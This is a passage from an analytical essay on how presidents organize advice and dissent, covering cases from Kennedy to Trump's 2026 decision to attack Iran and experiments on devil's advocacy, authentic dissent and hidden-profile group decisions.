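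Both main options therefore had senior advocates. The president took part but stayed away from some sessions so that his advisers would speak more freely. This relaxed one of George's conditions in order to reduce the deference that had spoiled the Bay of Pigs meetings.

The group had no neutral custodian. Bundy argued for an air strike during part of the week, and Robert Kennedy, who questioned the others hard, became a strong opponent of a surprise attack. The debate stayed fairly balanced anyway, probably because powerful men held both positions and the president badly wanted to avoid a second Bay of Pigs.

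The shortage of time was partly the administration's fault. In a passage quoted in The New York Review of Books, Bundy recalled that nobody had thought it necessary in September to plan for Moscow ignoring American warnings. He called this "a failure of foresight" that meant Kennedy had to begin "almost from a standing start".

Kennedy also made some important choices outside the group. On October 27 the ExComm discussed trading American missiles in Turkey for the Soviet ones in Cuba, and many members objected. That evening Kennedy had his brother privately assure the Soviet ambassador that the missiles in Turkey would be removed, and only a handful of members knew. In George's model the executive is a magistrate who may overrule his advisers, but most of Kennedy's advisers could not challenge the promise because they did not know about it.

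Published accounts of the crisis left this promise out for years. Welch and Blight, in *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, introduced transcripts of the ExComm's discussions when scholars were only beginning to see such records. Michael Dobbs, in *Why We Should Still Study the Cuban Missile Crisis*, notes that some scholars now doubt the crisis's value as a model for crisis decisions. The crisis is still good evidence that real argument is possible under extreme pressure. The quality of that argument is harder to judge because for decades the main witnesses were Kennedy's admirers.

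### Ford and Carter

In 1974, President Ford set up the Economic Policy Board, which handled matters such as inflation, taxes and trade. Treasury Secretary William Simon chaired it, while White House aide William Seidman managed the process and made sure that officials with a stake in a decision were heard. Roger Porter, who served on the board's staff, later wrote a book about it. As Pfiffner (2005) notes in *Presidential Decision Making*, Porter distinguished three ways of organizing advice: adhocracy, in which the president hands out assignments as problems arise; centralized management by the White House staff; and multiple advocacy. Porter treated the board as an example of multiple advocacy.

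By Porter's account, nearly all of George's conditions held. Department heads argued their own views, Seidman acted as an honest broker, Ford heard the disagreements himself, and there was time to debate most economic questions. The board also met very often, which probably helped, because officials have more to lose by misrepresenting a colleague's position when they will soon face that colleague again.

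But Porter had helped run the organization he was assessing. His evidence can show that Ford heard competing arguments, but not that Ford made better economic decisions than he would have under another system.

Moens thinks President Carter's foreign policymaking in his first two years closely approximated multiple advocacy. He examined Carter's 1977 proposal for deep cuts in nuclear arsenals, the war in the Horn of Africa, the opening of full relations with China, and the fall of the Shah of Iran. Carter had advisers who sincerely disagreed. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance favored patient negotiation with Moscow, while national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski wanted a harder line.

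Carter participated heavily, and except perhaps over Iran he had time. But he had given the custodian's job to Zbigniew Brzezinski, one of the two main antagonists. Brzezinski's staff wrote the summaries of meetings that went to the president, and Cyrus Vance, the other antagonist, complained that he could not check them first. Brzezinski also conducted diplomacy himself, traveling to Beijing in May 1978 and keeping his own channel to the Shah's ambassador in Washington during the Iranian revolution. He therefore had advantages in access and information that a custodian is supposed to correct.

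Moens blames the breakdown on restricted information and participation, not on advocacy itself. He recommends that presidents appoint advisers with a reasonable range of opinions and insist on hearing about every policy debate among them. This is sensible advice, but it gives the president back much of the work that George wanted the custodian to do.

### Comparing decisions

John Burke and Fred Greenstein compared Eisenhower's 1954 decision about Vietnam with Lyndon Johnson's 1965 decision to escalate the American war there. In their 1989 book, which Pfiffner summarizes, they conclude that Eisenhower's system brought out conflicting views for explicit consideration, while Johnson's tended to narrow his options. Eisenhower said the only way he knew to be sure of doing his best was to gather the responsible officials and "listen to them debate". According to a memorandum by CIA director John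 McCone, Johnson wanted "no more divisions of opinion, no more bickering". Burke and Greenstein add that Johnson discouraged open exchange but did not shut off all disagreement. George Ball, for example, argued against escalation in 1965.

Both decisions concerned Vietnam, but most other circumstances differed. In 1954, intervention meant joining a French war that was already going badly. By 1965, the United States had supported South Vietnam for a decade and feared its collapse. Both presidents also seem to have formed strong views before the main debates. Eisenhower's better process may have helped him stay out of the war, or he may have tolerated open argument because it supported the view he already held.

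The same system may also suit one president and fail another. Pfiffner cites a 1998 study by Meena Bose, which found Eisenhower's formal system superior to Kennedy's looser one, and Paul Kowert's 2002 argument that presidents such as Eisenhower do best with conflicting advice, while others, such as Reagan, are more comfortable with consensus and a small circle. If Kowert is right, comparing systems without considering the president can mislead. William Newmann found that most presidents start with a fairly formal process and eventually rely on a few trusted advisers, so a president's system may change during his time in office.

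Other researchers have looked for a pattern across many decisions. Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, examined how presidents handled nineteen crises after the Second World War. They checked each for seven symptoms of defective decision-making that Janis and Leon Mann had proposed:

- surveying too few alternatives;
- neglecting important objectives;
- failing to examine the risks of the preferred choice;
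- searching poorly for information;
- interpreting information in a biased way;
- failing to reconsider rejected alternatives;
- neglecting plans for implementation and for things going wrong.

Outside experts rated how each crisis affected American vital interests and international conflict. Crises with many symptoms tended to end worse on both measures. This supports the general idea that careful procedures help. But the symptoms describe how well leaders examined a problem, and a president could avoid all seven without using George's system.

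Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, challenged the study by re-examining the missile crisis. He found serious problems and blamed them chiefly on sources that looked incomplete in light of new evidence. Herek, Janis and Huth replied in the same journal that his reassessment contained major errors. Whoever was right, the dispute is troubling for the whole method. If scholars cannot agree on how to score the best-documented case, the scores for the other eighteen are probably uncertain too, and with so few cases a handful of changes could alter the result.

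In *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, Schafer and Crichlow (2002) studied a larger sample of 31 decisions from 1975 to 1993. Twenty-one foreign policy experts rated the outcomes in a survey, while Schafer and Crichlow scored the processes themselves from case studies. Using regressions, which estimate how outcomes vary with several factors at once, they found that both the group's structure and its handling of information were linked to results for national interests and the level of conflict. Features of the situation mattered very little, which counts against the explanation that easy problems produce both careful deliberation and good outcomes.

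Both studies used outside experts to rate outcomes, but hindsight can still bias the scoring of the process. The people scoring it usually know the outcome, and so did the historians and participants whose accounts they read. Investigators look for ignored warnings after a disaster and nearly always find some, but few people look for them after a success. If the missile crisis had ended in war, Bundy's missing contingency plans and Kennedy's secrecy would probably be famous examples of bad process.

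A stricter test would give coders only documents written before the decision, with names and places removed, and have different people rate the outcome. This might work for obscure decisions, but any specialist would recognize the missile crisis. Even if coders didn't recognize the case, a link between better debates and better outcomes wouldn't show that the debates helped, because capable presidents may organize better debates and also make better choices for other reasons.

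In *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making*, their review of thirty years of research, George and Stern mostly had to rely on evidence with these weaknesses. They gave multiple advocacy qualified support and concluded that devil's advocacy helps somewhat against conformity but is seriously difficult to put into practice. George was reviewing his own proposal, so the verdict on multiple advocacy is less independent than it looks.

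In *Bureaucracies at War*, Tyler Jost combines an original cross-national data set with histories of China, India, Pakistan and the United States to ask why leaders start conflicts that they lose. *Decision-Making During International Crisis*, which applies his framework to six American crises, lists his three types of institution as integrated, siloed and fragmented. They differ in how well the leader can search the bureaucracy for information and how freely departments share it with each other. Jost finds that integrated institutions, which are strong in both respects, give leaders the best information.

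In *An Institutional Theory of Miscalculation*, Jost (2024) argues that many leaders do without the institutions that would inform them best because those institutions also give the bureaucracy more power to punish them. Leaders therefore face a trade-off between good information and political security, and one who fears a coup, a leak or an impeachment may rationally accept worse advice. This is a stronger explanation than the usual one, that some leaders dislike argument.

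But better institutions cannot make up for a one-sided set of advisers. *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making* (Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, 2024) used machine learning to estimate how hawkish 1,134 Cold War decision-makers were. Leaders became more likely to choose conflict as hawks dominated the debate, even after the researchers accounted for leaders' own dispositions. A custodian who gives every adviser equal time will still produce a hawkish debate if the president has appointed mostly hawks.

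### The American system in 2025 and 2026

The United States has recently moved far from George's design. Julia Curlee, who worked on the National Security Council until her removal in April 2025, writes in *The Purge* (2026) that on January 22, 2025, two days after President Trump returned to office, the White House told 160 career officials on loan to the council to clear their desks. On May 1 Trump removed his national security adviser, Mike Waltz, and made Secretary of State Marco Rubio acting adviser. Later that month the administration announced that it would cut the council's staff of about 350 roughly in half and transfer many of its powers to the State and Defense Departments, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025).

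By June 2025, Curlee writes, the council had fewer than fifty policy experts, compared with 186 at the end of the Biden administration. Press totals are larger partly because some include administrative and Situation Room staff. Congress limits the professional staff to 200 but has never set a minimum. In early 2025, new senior directors tried to restart working-level meetings between departments, but the White House suspended the meetings. Curlee wrote in July 2026 that the normal schedule had never resumed. According to Treverton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the director of national intelligence, who regularly took part in past debates, now attend only as needed.

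On September 22, 2026, Trump formally made Rubio's temporary double role permanent, naming him national security adviser while he remained secretary of state, according to Martinez (2026) in *Marco Rubio Appointed as Trump's Permanent National Security Advisor*. Only Henry Kissinger had held both posts at the same time before, from 1973 to 1975.

Supporters of the new arrangement think the old council slowed decisions and tried to run policy itself. A senior official told Axios that elaborate procedures may be necessary when departments fight each other, but that Trump's cabinet secretaries like each other and "know they're there to execute the president's will". When Trump called for an end to sanctions on Syria, the secretaries simply told their deputies to carry out the order.

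Robert O'Brien, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, and Gray, his former chief of staff, proposed a policy staff of sixty. In *Now is the time to get the National Security Council right*, they argue that the staff should offer options and follow up on decisions without imposing its own preferences. Their model was Brent Scowcroft, who held the post under President George H. W. Bush and whom many regard as the best national security adviser.

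Dov Zakheim, a former Pentagon official, also invokes Scowcroft in The Hill's *Trump got this one right*. Scowcroft managed with no more than sixty professionals, whereas a staff of 200 under George W. Bush failed to reconcile the State and Defense Departments over Iraq. Zakheim argues that a small staff cannot stifle the views of cabinet members, and that Rubio's two jobs ensure that the State Department gets a proper hearing. The point about size is persuasive, and Alexander George never claimed that a custodian needed hundreds of people. But Scowcroft, unlike Rubio, did not run a department. Zakheim's case also assumes that cabinet members will offer the president real alternatives, but the official who spoke to Axios praised them for carrying out the president's will.

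Rubio has the leverage that Destler thought George's custodian lacked. But Kelly Adams-Smith, a retired diplomat who helped manage the council's process under Obama, argues that the double appointment has weakened both the State Department and the council. One person cannot do two full-time jobs, she writes, and a secretary of state cannot be an honest broker between his own department and the others. The president also loses a separate expert voice. Rubio advises on policy, defends it in public and carries it out, which are nearly all the roles that George thought a custodian should avoid.

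Jost's trade-off helps explain why Trump would accept these costs, since officials who knew a great deal could also hurt him. During his first term, career officials on the council became whistleblowers, and their disclosures led to his impeachment over Ukraine. Curlee thinks this convinced Trump and his aides that such officials were potential adversaries.

### The decision to attack Iran

The most important decision under this arrangement so far is the war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (The Irish Times, 2026), first published in The New York Times, reconstructs the debate from interviews with anonymous sources.

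On February 11 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, presented a plan in the Situation Room that he said would destroy Iran's missile program and have a good chance of overthrowing its government. American intelligence officials assessed the plan overnight and judged that the United States could kill Iran's supreme leader and cripple its military, but that an uprising and a new secular government were unrealistic. The next day the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, told Trump that the talk of regime change was "farcical", and Rubio agreed.

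This was the kind of fast, independent check on a plan's main assumptions that Kennedy had lacked before the Bay of Pigs. Trump also heard sincere opposition. Vice President JD Vance warned him in front of the others about regional chaos, casualties and damage to his political coalition. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, described the shortage of interceptor missiles and the danger that Iran would block the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes.

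But nobody turned these doubts into a competing plan. Rubio preferred continued economic and diplomatic pressure on Iran to a full-scale war, but he did not try to talk Trump out of the attack. Caine presented risks and refused to take a position, and some listeners thought he was arguing every side at once. The organizers kept the group so small that the treasury and energy secretaries, who would have to deal with an oil crisis, took no part. At the final meeting on February 26, Trump asked each person for their view. JD Vance said, "You know I think this is a bad idea", but promised his support. Most of the others deferred or offered no opinion, much as Kennedy's advisers had when he polled them in April 1961.

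A neutral custodian could have asked someone to argue for continued pressure, given that person a staff, and brought in the officials responsible for oil. Rubio was badly placed to do this because he would have been organizing the case for his own preference against a war the president wanted. A neutral custodian might not have changed the decision either. Several advisers believed that Trump had effectively made up his mind weeks before, and he had dismissed the danger to the strait because he expected Iran to give in first. In a March interview that Treverton quotes, Trump said of his advisers, "I convince them all to, let's do it my way."

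Iran did close the strait. Curlee argues that a working council would have identified such consequences in advance, but she also reports that the Joint Chiefs had warned Trump about this one. Just Security likewise says the warning reached leaders, and attributes the failure to their giving more weight to people who made war sound easier. It is not clear that a larger staff would have changed this.

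Her case is stronger on preparation. About half a million Americans lived in the Middle East, and the State Department did not urge them to leave until two days after the strikes began, when airspace across the region had already closed. Departments could have planned an evacuation without changing the president's mind, but they needed to work out the consequences of his decision together, which is what the suspended meetings were for.

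## Do assigned critics improve decisions in experiments?

In a laboratory, researchers can give many groups the same problem and assign critics to only some of them, which they can't do with a real decision about war. Management researchers mostly compared groups with and without an assigned critic, and usually found that the critic helped. Social psychologists later compared assigned critics with critics who seemed sincere, and usually found that the assigned critics did worse. These results are compatible, since an assigned critic can be better than no critic and still worse than a sincere one. But a few experiments suggest that an assigned critic may not help at all, or may even make people surer of what they already thought.

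### The management experiments

In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry and consensus. Business students worked in small groups on a written case about a company. Each group had to recommend a strategy and list the assumptions behind it.

The groups that used organized conflict split in half, and one half wrote down a recommendation and its assumptions. In the devil's advocacy groups, the other half attacked the recommendation without offering one of its own. The first half then revised it, and the two halves repeated the process until everybody could accept the result. In the dialectical inquiry groups, the other half wrote a counter-plan based on opposite assumptions. The two halves debated until they agreed on which assumptions to keep, and then worked out recommendations that fit them. The consensus groups talked the case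 through and tried to agree.

Judges rated the recommendations and assumptions of groups that used dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy as better than those of consensus groups. They also rated the assumptions from dialectical inquiry as better than those from devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to keep working together and more accepting of their group's decision.

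*Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) reported similar results for fast-advancing middle managers involved in strategic planning. The groups with organized conflict again made better decisions than the consensus groups. Their members reported rethinking their own assumptions more, but again accepted the group's decision less. This time there was no difference between devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry. As the managers gained experience with their assigned method, all three kinds of group made better decisions in less time and their members reacted more favorably, so some of the discomfort probably came from using an unfamiliar procedure.

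Lower acceptance could matter a great deal in a government, where the people who argue about a policy often have to carry it out. Destler criticized George for neglecting implementation. No one in these experiments had to implement a decision, so the researchers could measure whether members liked it but not whether they would have been slow to carry it out.

One explanation for the better decisions is that conflict helps a group use its members' existing abilities. *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) compared each group's work with the average quality of its members' individual work. Groups using devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry did significantly better than their average member, but consensus groups did not. On this evidence, a business that asks a few people to reach consensus cannot count on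 a better result than one of them would typically produce alone.

A strategy case has no correct answer, so "better" here means that judges preferred it. A group that has spent an hour answering objections may write a document that looks more thorough, whether or not the strategy would work. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), a report on two experiments with business students and experienced managers, partly avoids this problem because the participants ran companies in a simulation called the Executive Game. It reports that dialectical inquiry left the companies better positioned for the long term than devil's advocacy or consensus did. Participants were also more satisfied with dialectical inquiry, which contradicts the earlier finding that people prefer consensus. Debate may be more enjoyable as part of a game, but the experiments cannot show that.

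Researchers have never settled whether dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy is better. Much of the early work used a task in which people learn to predict an outcome from several imperfect clues, and the findings conflicted. Schweiger and Finger (1984) found signs that the order in which participants received the material could affect the results, and seriously questioned whether earlier experimenters had implemented the two methods properly. Dialectical inquiry did better in 1991, and on one measure in 1986, but not in 1989. For an executive, whether he uses organized criticism seems to matter more than which version he picks.

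### Better than an expert's report

The usual source for the claim that devil's advocates improve decisions is a 1990 meta-analysis by Charles Schwenk, which statistically combined the results of earlier experiments. Its main baseline was the "expert" approach, in which staff experts analyze a problem and the decision-maker works from their proposed solution.

Schwenk had used this baseline in his own experiments. In *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* (1984), he gave participants a company case and asked them for alternative strategies and recommendations. Some got the expert treatment, others devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry, either in writing or on videotape, and there was also a control group. The critic in such an experiment is a document or a recording, so it cannot respond to participants' objections.

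Valacich and Schwenk's *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision* summarizes earlier research as showing that both techniques improve on expert-based approaches that involve no conflict. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) describe Schwenk's result more narrowly, as showing that individuals who encountered a devil's advocate made better judgments than those who did not.

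This finding is useful because leaders, much like Kennedy before the Bay of Pigs, are often in the position of the participants who saw only the expert's proposal. Schwenk's result suggests that even an assigned critique is better than none. But the baseline is easy to beat, because a critique gives readers more to think about than the proposal alone. A critique from a real opponent might have helped as much or more, and an experiment can only test this if it includes a real opponent, or someone the participants believe is one.

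### Does the critic have to mean it?

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, had long doubted that role-playing could reproduce the effects of real dissent. She and her colleagues published two experiments on this in 2001, which she describes in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

In one experiment, groups of four decided how much money an injured person should receive for pain and suffering. The members sat at a table, separated by partitions, and communicated only by computer. They could choose among eight ranges, the highest of which was over $525,000. Everyone started below $150,000, as Nemeth expected from testing the case beforehand. Each member then read arguments that seemed to come from the other three but that the researchers had prepared. Two of these supposed colleagues agreed with the participant, and the third either agreed too or argued for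 a high award. Some participants believed that the high award was the dissenter's true opinion, while others read the same arguments but believed that the experimenter had asked the dissenter to play devil's advocate.

Afterward the participants listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted these, separated original thoughts from paraphrases of others, and noted which side each supported. People who had faced authentic dissent generally produced the most original thoughts, balanced between the two sides. People who had faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts in favor of their initial position than those who had faced authentic dissent. Nemeth concludes that the people who faced the devil's advocate seemed to be convincing themselves they had been right all along.

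That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The researchers measured what people thought about, not whether they became more confident or made a worse award. Nemeth also compares devil's advocacy with authentic dissent, so the difference does not establish that a devil's advocate is worse than no dissenter. And defending a position against criticism is not always a mistake, since some of those participants may have been thinking of good answers to the arguments for a high award. Still, a devil's advocate is meant to get people to consider what is wrong with their own view, and on this measure the role-player did that less well than someone who said the same things and seemed to believe them.

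The other experiment, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), tested whether a better devil's advocate could be as effective as an authentic dissenter. Groups discussed a management problem by computer for eight rounds, and an accomplice of the researchers typed dissenting comments from a script. She was an ordinary dissenter in one condition and a devil's advocate in the other three. In those three, the participants either did not know her real opinion, knew that she agreed with the majority, or knew that she believed what the experimenter had asked her to argue. Afterward each participant wrote down as many solutions as possible, and the researchers scored the number and quality of the solutions.

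Almost everyone had expected the devil's advocate's real opinion to matter, according to Spirituality & Health, but it made no difference on any measure. All three versions of the devil's advocate did worse than authentic dissent. This is most surprising for the one who believed her own arguments, because she differed from the authentic dissenter only in having been asked to play the part. She used the same words, and the participants knew that she held the view she was defending.

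Nemeth suggests two reasons. A person who dissents without being asked shows courage, which leads others to wonder whether she might be right. People also interact differently with someone playing a role, because they cannot persuade her to change her position. The experiment was not designed to separate these explanations. It does show that the effect of dissent depends on how listeners understand it, since the "authentic" dissenter was also reading from a script.

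This is a problem for multiple advocacy as well as devil's advocacy. If the other advisers know that George's custodian recruited someone to argue for a neglected option, they may think he is playing a role even though he believes what he says. Kennan faced this risk in Project Solarium, where he was assigned to argue for his own policy. If Nemeth's result applies to governments, a custodian should help a dissenter prepare but let him present the case as his own. However, her participants were strangers typing to one another, while officials who had known Kennan for years had much better evidence of his views than an experimenter's label.

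After dropping the traditional devil's advocate, the Catholic Church tried an authentic critic. When it was considering Mother Teresa for sainthood, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to argue against her. The Church heard his argument and decided it was irrelevant. Nemeth suspects that he still caused the Church to examine the evidence better, and she may be right, but this single case is not evidence of that effect.

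### What groups choose to read

Another way to measure the value of dissent is to see whether a group looks for evidence against its own view. *Biased Information Search in Homogeneous Groups* (Kerschreiter, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, 2008) describes a typical experiment. A group makes a preliminary decision, such as which of two countries a company should invest in. The experimenter then offers it more articles by experts, each with a one-sentence summary showing which side it supports, and the group chooses which to read. Groups whose members all agree mostly choose articles that support their view. They are more one-sided than their members' individual choices would predict, so the discussion itself makes the bias worse. Groups whose members disagree are less one-sided than their members' individual choices would predict.

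*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) compared authentic and contrived dissent among 201 employees and managers from companies and public organizations, a more realistic sample than the usual undergraduates. In each three-person group, either everyone preferred the same option or one person disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used devil's advocacy. Real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to prevent a one-sided search for information.

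In a review of their own research, Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) report that devil's advocacy still reduces the bias, though less than authentic dissent does. This result is milder than Nemeth's. The groups in these studies discussed a problem face to face, so a devil's advocate could respond to what the others said, which is impossible with a prepared script.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey also found that confidence was an important link between dissent and the search for information. Groups that are less sure of themselves have more reason to read the other side. Kerschreiter and colleagues tested whether preparing for a debate would also give like-minded groups a reason to do so. They asked groups of trainee sergeants at a German naval college whether Germany should replace conscription with a professional army. Some groups expected to write an essay justifying their answer, and others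 expected a debate in which they would have to refute the arguments against it. The groups that expected a debate were just as one-sided in their choice of articles as the others. On average, the groups chose 2.3 supporting articles and 0.9 opposing ones.

Secondary-school students considering whether to shorten their studies by a year chose their reading more sensibly. They strongly preferred supporting articles when they expected to justify their decision, but not when they expected to refute objections. In a further experiment, the researchers traced the difference to confidence. Moderately confident groups adjusted their reading to the task, but highly confident groups looked for support whichever task they expected.

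One argument for a permanent devil's advocate is that planners who expect a critic will look for weaknesses in their plans beforehand. These experiments suggest that this works with groups that have some doubts, but it may fail with very confident groups, which most need a critic.

### Problems with a right answer

More original ideas and more balanced reading do not necessarily lead to better decisions. To test directly whether decisions improve, researchers need a problem with a correct answer that a group can miss, such as a hidden profile.

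A hidden profile is a problem in which people can identify the best option only by combining facts that each of them holds alone. Stasser and Titus (1985), who invented this kind of experiment, illustrate the idea with three people choosing between option A, which has seven points in its favor, and option B, which has four. Everyone knows all four points for B and one of the points for A, and each person also knows two points for A that nobody else has. Each of them therefore sees four points for B and three for A, and prefers B. If they shared everything they know, they would see that A has more points in its favor.

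Groups are bad at pooling information that is divided among their members. In the original experiment, 83 percent of groups chose correctly when every member had all the information, but only 18 percent did when it was divided up. One main reason is that people tend to compare preferences and settle on the popular one before they have exchanged many facts. The other is that when they do exchange facts, those that everybody knows come up more often because more people can mention them.

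Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to help, but groups that were supposed to disagree found the right answer 12 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for groups that were supposed to agree. However, the researchers had tried to create disagreement by giving people different information, and this often failed. According to a later estimate, at most 15 of their 57 groups had the intended pattern of opinions.

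Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, solved this problem by finding out what people thought before putting them into groups. They asked German university students to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. Candidate C had seven good qualities and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. But each student saw only part of this information, in which C had three good qualities and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and two bad. In an earlier test, 87 percent of people with all the information chose C, compared with 11 percent of those with partial information.

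The students studied their information, gave it back and stated a preference. The researchers then formed three-person groups based on these preferences. The groups had no time limit and had to reach a unanimous decision. The table shows the results for the 135 groups in the analysis.

| Group | Number of groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Every member had all the information | 19 | 100% |
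| Divided information, all preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Divided information, members disagreed but all were wrong | 46 | 26% |
| Divided information, members disagreed and one preferred the best candidate | 42 | 62% |

Disagreement therefore helped even when nobody was right at the start. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes, compared with 15 for those that agreed, and mentioned 71 percent of the available facts instead of 54 percent. One of the groups that agreed mentioned no facts. Its members told one another whom they preferred, saw that they agreed and stopped. In the groups that disagreed, the longer discussion brought out more about the best candidate, although nobody had set out to defend him. It made no difference to the final decision whether one person disagreed with two others or all three had different favorites.

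The evidence that dissent helps is weaker when the dissenters were wrong. The difference between 7 and 26 percent was barely statistically significant, and roughly three quarters of these groups still chose badly. The increase to 62 percent is much more secure statistically, but the researchers could not randomly assign people to prefer the best candidate, and those who preferred him despite misleading information may have been unusual in other ways. Even so, groups benefited most from having a member who already leaned toward the right answer. These members could not prove that they were right, because they had no more information than anyone else, but they kept the discussion on the candidate whom the others would have ignored.

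Schulz-Hardt and colleagues accept that assigned critics improved group decisions in earlier experiments, but point out that the benefit may have come from the structure that devil's advocacy gives a discussion rather than from dissent. Their own groups had no devil's advocates, so their results do not show how much an assigned critic would have helped on the same problem.

### Assigned advocates and hidden information

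Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006), in *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making*, tested assigned advocates on hidden profiles. They noticed that in earlier experiments on devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry, all members of a group had received the same information about the problem. An assigned critic could help them use that information better, but they had no new facts to learn from one another. An individual reading a critique alone might have gained just as much.

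In one experiment, 84 students formed 28 three-person groups, and each group worked on four problems, such as choosing an apartment or a manager. Half of the groups discussed the problems freely. In the other half, each member argued for one of the three options for three minutes, regardless of their own opinion. Members then switched options twice, so that everyone argued for all three. After these nine minutes, they had four more to talk freely and decide.

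The procedure brought more information into the discussion. The advocates mentioned 44 percent of the facts that only one person held, compared with 38 percent in the free discussions, and they improved with practice, from 37 percent on the first problem to 49 percent on the fourth. But their decisions were no better. The first three problems were hidden profiles, and overall, groups of both kinds found the best option only 7 percent of the time. In 74 of 81 cases, they chose what most or all of their members had preferred before the discussion. No group found a right answer that none of its members had favored at the start.

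The researchers think people heard the new facts but discounted them. In a 2003 experiment, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave individuals a written record of a fictitious discussion that contained all the information. Most who had already formed a wrong preference kept it because they judged the facts supporting it to be more credible and important. Participants who had formed no preference usually chose correctly from the same record.

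With only 28 groups, the experiment had about an even chance of detecting a medium-sized improvement, so it cannot rule one out. The problems were also very hard. In about three quarters of the cases, all three members initially preferred the worst of the three options. Rotating the roles every three minutes may also have weakened devil's advocacy, because it is hard to take a critic seriously when he has just argued the opposite and will soon switch again.

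Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013) found in *Uncovering hidden profiles* that groups using devil's advocacy made better decisions on a hidden profile than groups that discussed it freely. They acknowledge that the benefit may be smaller when the hidden profile is stronger, which could explain why Greitemeyer's groups did not improve. The devil's advocacy groups also had more personal friction, which the researchers warn could interfere with carrying out the decision. They recommend the technique only for teams that already have strong habits of critical thinking and constructive argument.

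But teams with such habits may need the technique less. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Postmes, Spears and Cihangir in which norms that favored critical discussion were enough to improve decisions on a hidden profile. If that is right, a leader could get some of the benefit without appointing a critic, by changing what his advisers expect of one another.

An assigned critic's usefulness therefore depends on where the missing information is. An aide with a map could have spotted the swamps at the Bay of Pigs. But without the CIA analysts' reports on Castro's popularity, he could only have asked in general terms whether Cubans would rebel. George made the custodian responsible for problems like getting him those reports.

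### When assigned critics join a real disagreement

Most of these experiments treat authentic and contrived dissent as alternatives, but an executive can use both. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) tested the combination on a problem familiar in war, the tendency to put more resources into a losing course of action.

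Participants first decided individually how to divide money between two alternatives. The researchers then formed three-person groups whose members either agreed or disagreed, and in some groups of each kind one member played devil's advocate. The groups made a series of decisions, and those with both real disagreement and a devil's advocate were less inclined to escalate.

One possible reason is that a real dissenter finds it easier to speak up after a devil's advocate has already criticized the plan. The advocate may also find better arguments when someone in the group believes them. These are guesses, and the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. The groups that escalated less also may not have decided better, since persisting after a loss is sometimes reasonable, and the researchers discuss how rational this behavior was. But the finding suggests that a devil's advocate may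 work best where there is already some disagreement to draw out, and not as a replacement for it.

### Why the two literatures seem to disagree

Most of the apparent conflict between the management researchers and the social psychologists arises because they compared and measured different things.

| Study | Comparison | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schweiger and colleagues, 1986 and 1989 | Assigned conflict against consensus | Judged quality of decisions | Assigned conflict better, but less accepted |
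| Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis | Devil's advocacy against an expert's proposal alone | Quality of judgments | Devil's advocacy better |
| Nemeth and colleagues | Devil's advocacy against authentic dissent | Number and quality of solutions | Authentic dissent better |
| Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey | Devil's advocacy and authentic dissent | Bias in the search for information | Authentic dissent more effective |
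| Greitemeyer and colleagues | Rotating assigned advocates against free discussion | Correct choice | No clear difference |
| Waddell and colleagues | Devil's advocacy against free discussion | Quality of decisions on a hidden profile | Devil's advocacy better, with more friction |

Assigned critics usually improve the result compared with an unchallenged proposal or a friendly discussion. They do worse than real dissenters on the measures researchers have used. No experiment in the table compares the two on a problem with a known right answer, so the claim that authentic dissent leads to more correct decisions than devil's advocacy is a reasonable inference rather than a direct finding.

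Nemeth's idea that devil's advocates entrench people is harder to reconcile with the better decisions that Schweiger's groups made. A likely explanation is that the critics had different powers. Participants in Nemeth's experiments read the objections and could ignore them. In Schweiger's, critics made up half of the group, and the group could not finish until the critics accepted the revised plan. The members who wrote the plan therefore had to respond, whether or not they thought the critics meant their objections. The benefit may come more from having to answer objections than from the critics' assigned role.

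The outcomes also differ in how much they matter to a leader. Nemeth's participants produced more and better ideas after authentic dissent, which is valuable early on, when nobody has a good option. A president choosing between two plans at the end of the process needs to know which will fail, and more ideas may not help him. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues similarly ask whether more creative solutions are necessarily better.

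Authentic dissent also has drawbacks. It takes longer, and in working groups it can reduce cohesion and lead people to withdraw from the task. De Dreu and Weingart note that disagreement before a discussion seems to improve group decisions, but that the benefit breaks down quickly as conflict intensifies. They also cite research by John Hollenbeck and colleagues on teams that advise a leader, which found that, other things being equal, members whose recommendations were unrelated or opposed were more valuable as a unit than members who tended to recommend the same thing, because similar recommendations are redundant. This supports appointing advisers who think differently, though they don't need to fight.

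### What the laboratory leaves out

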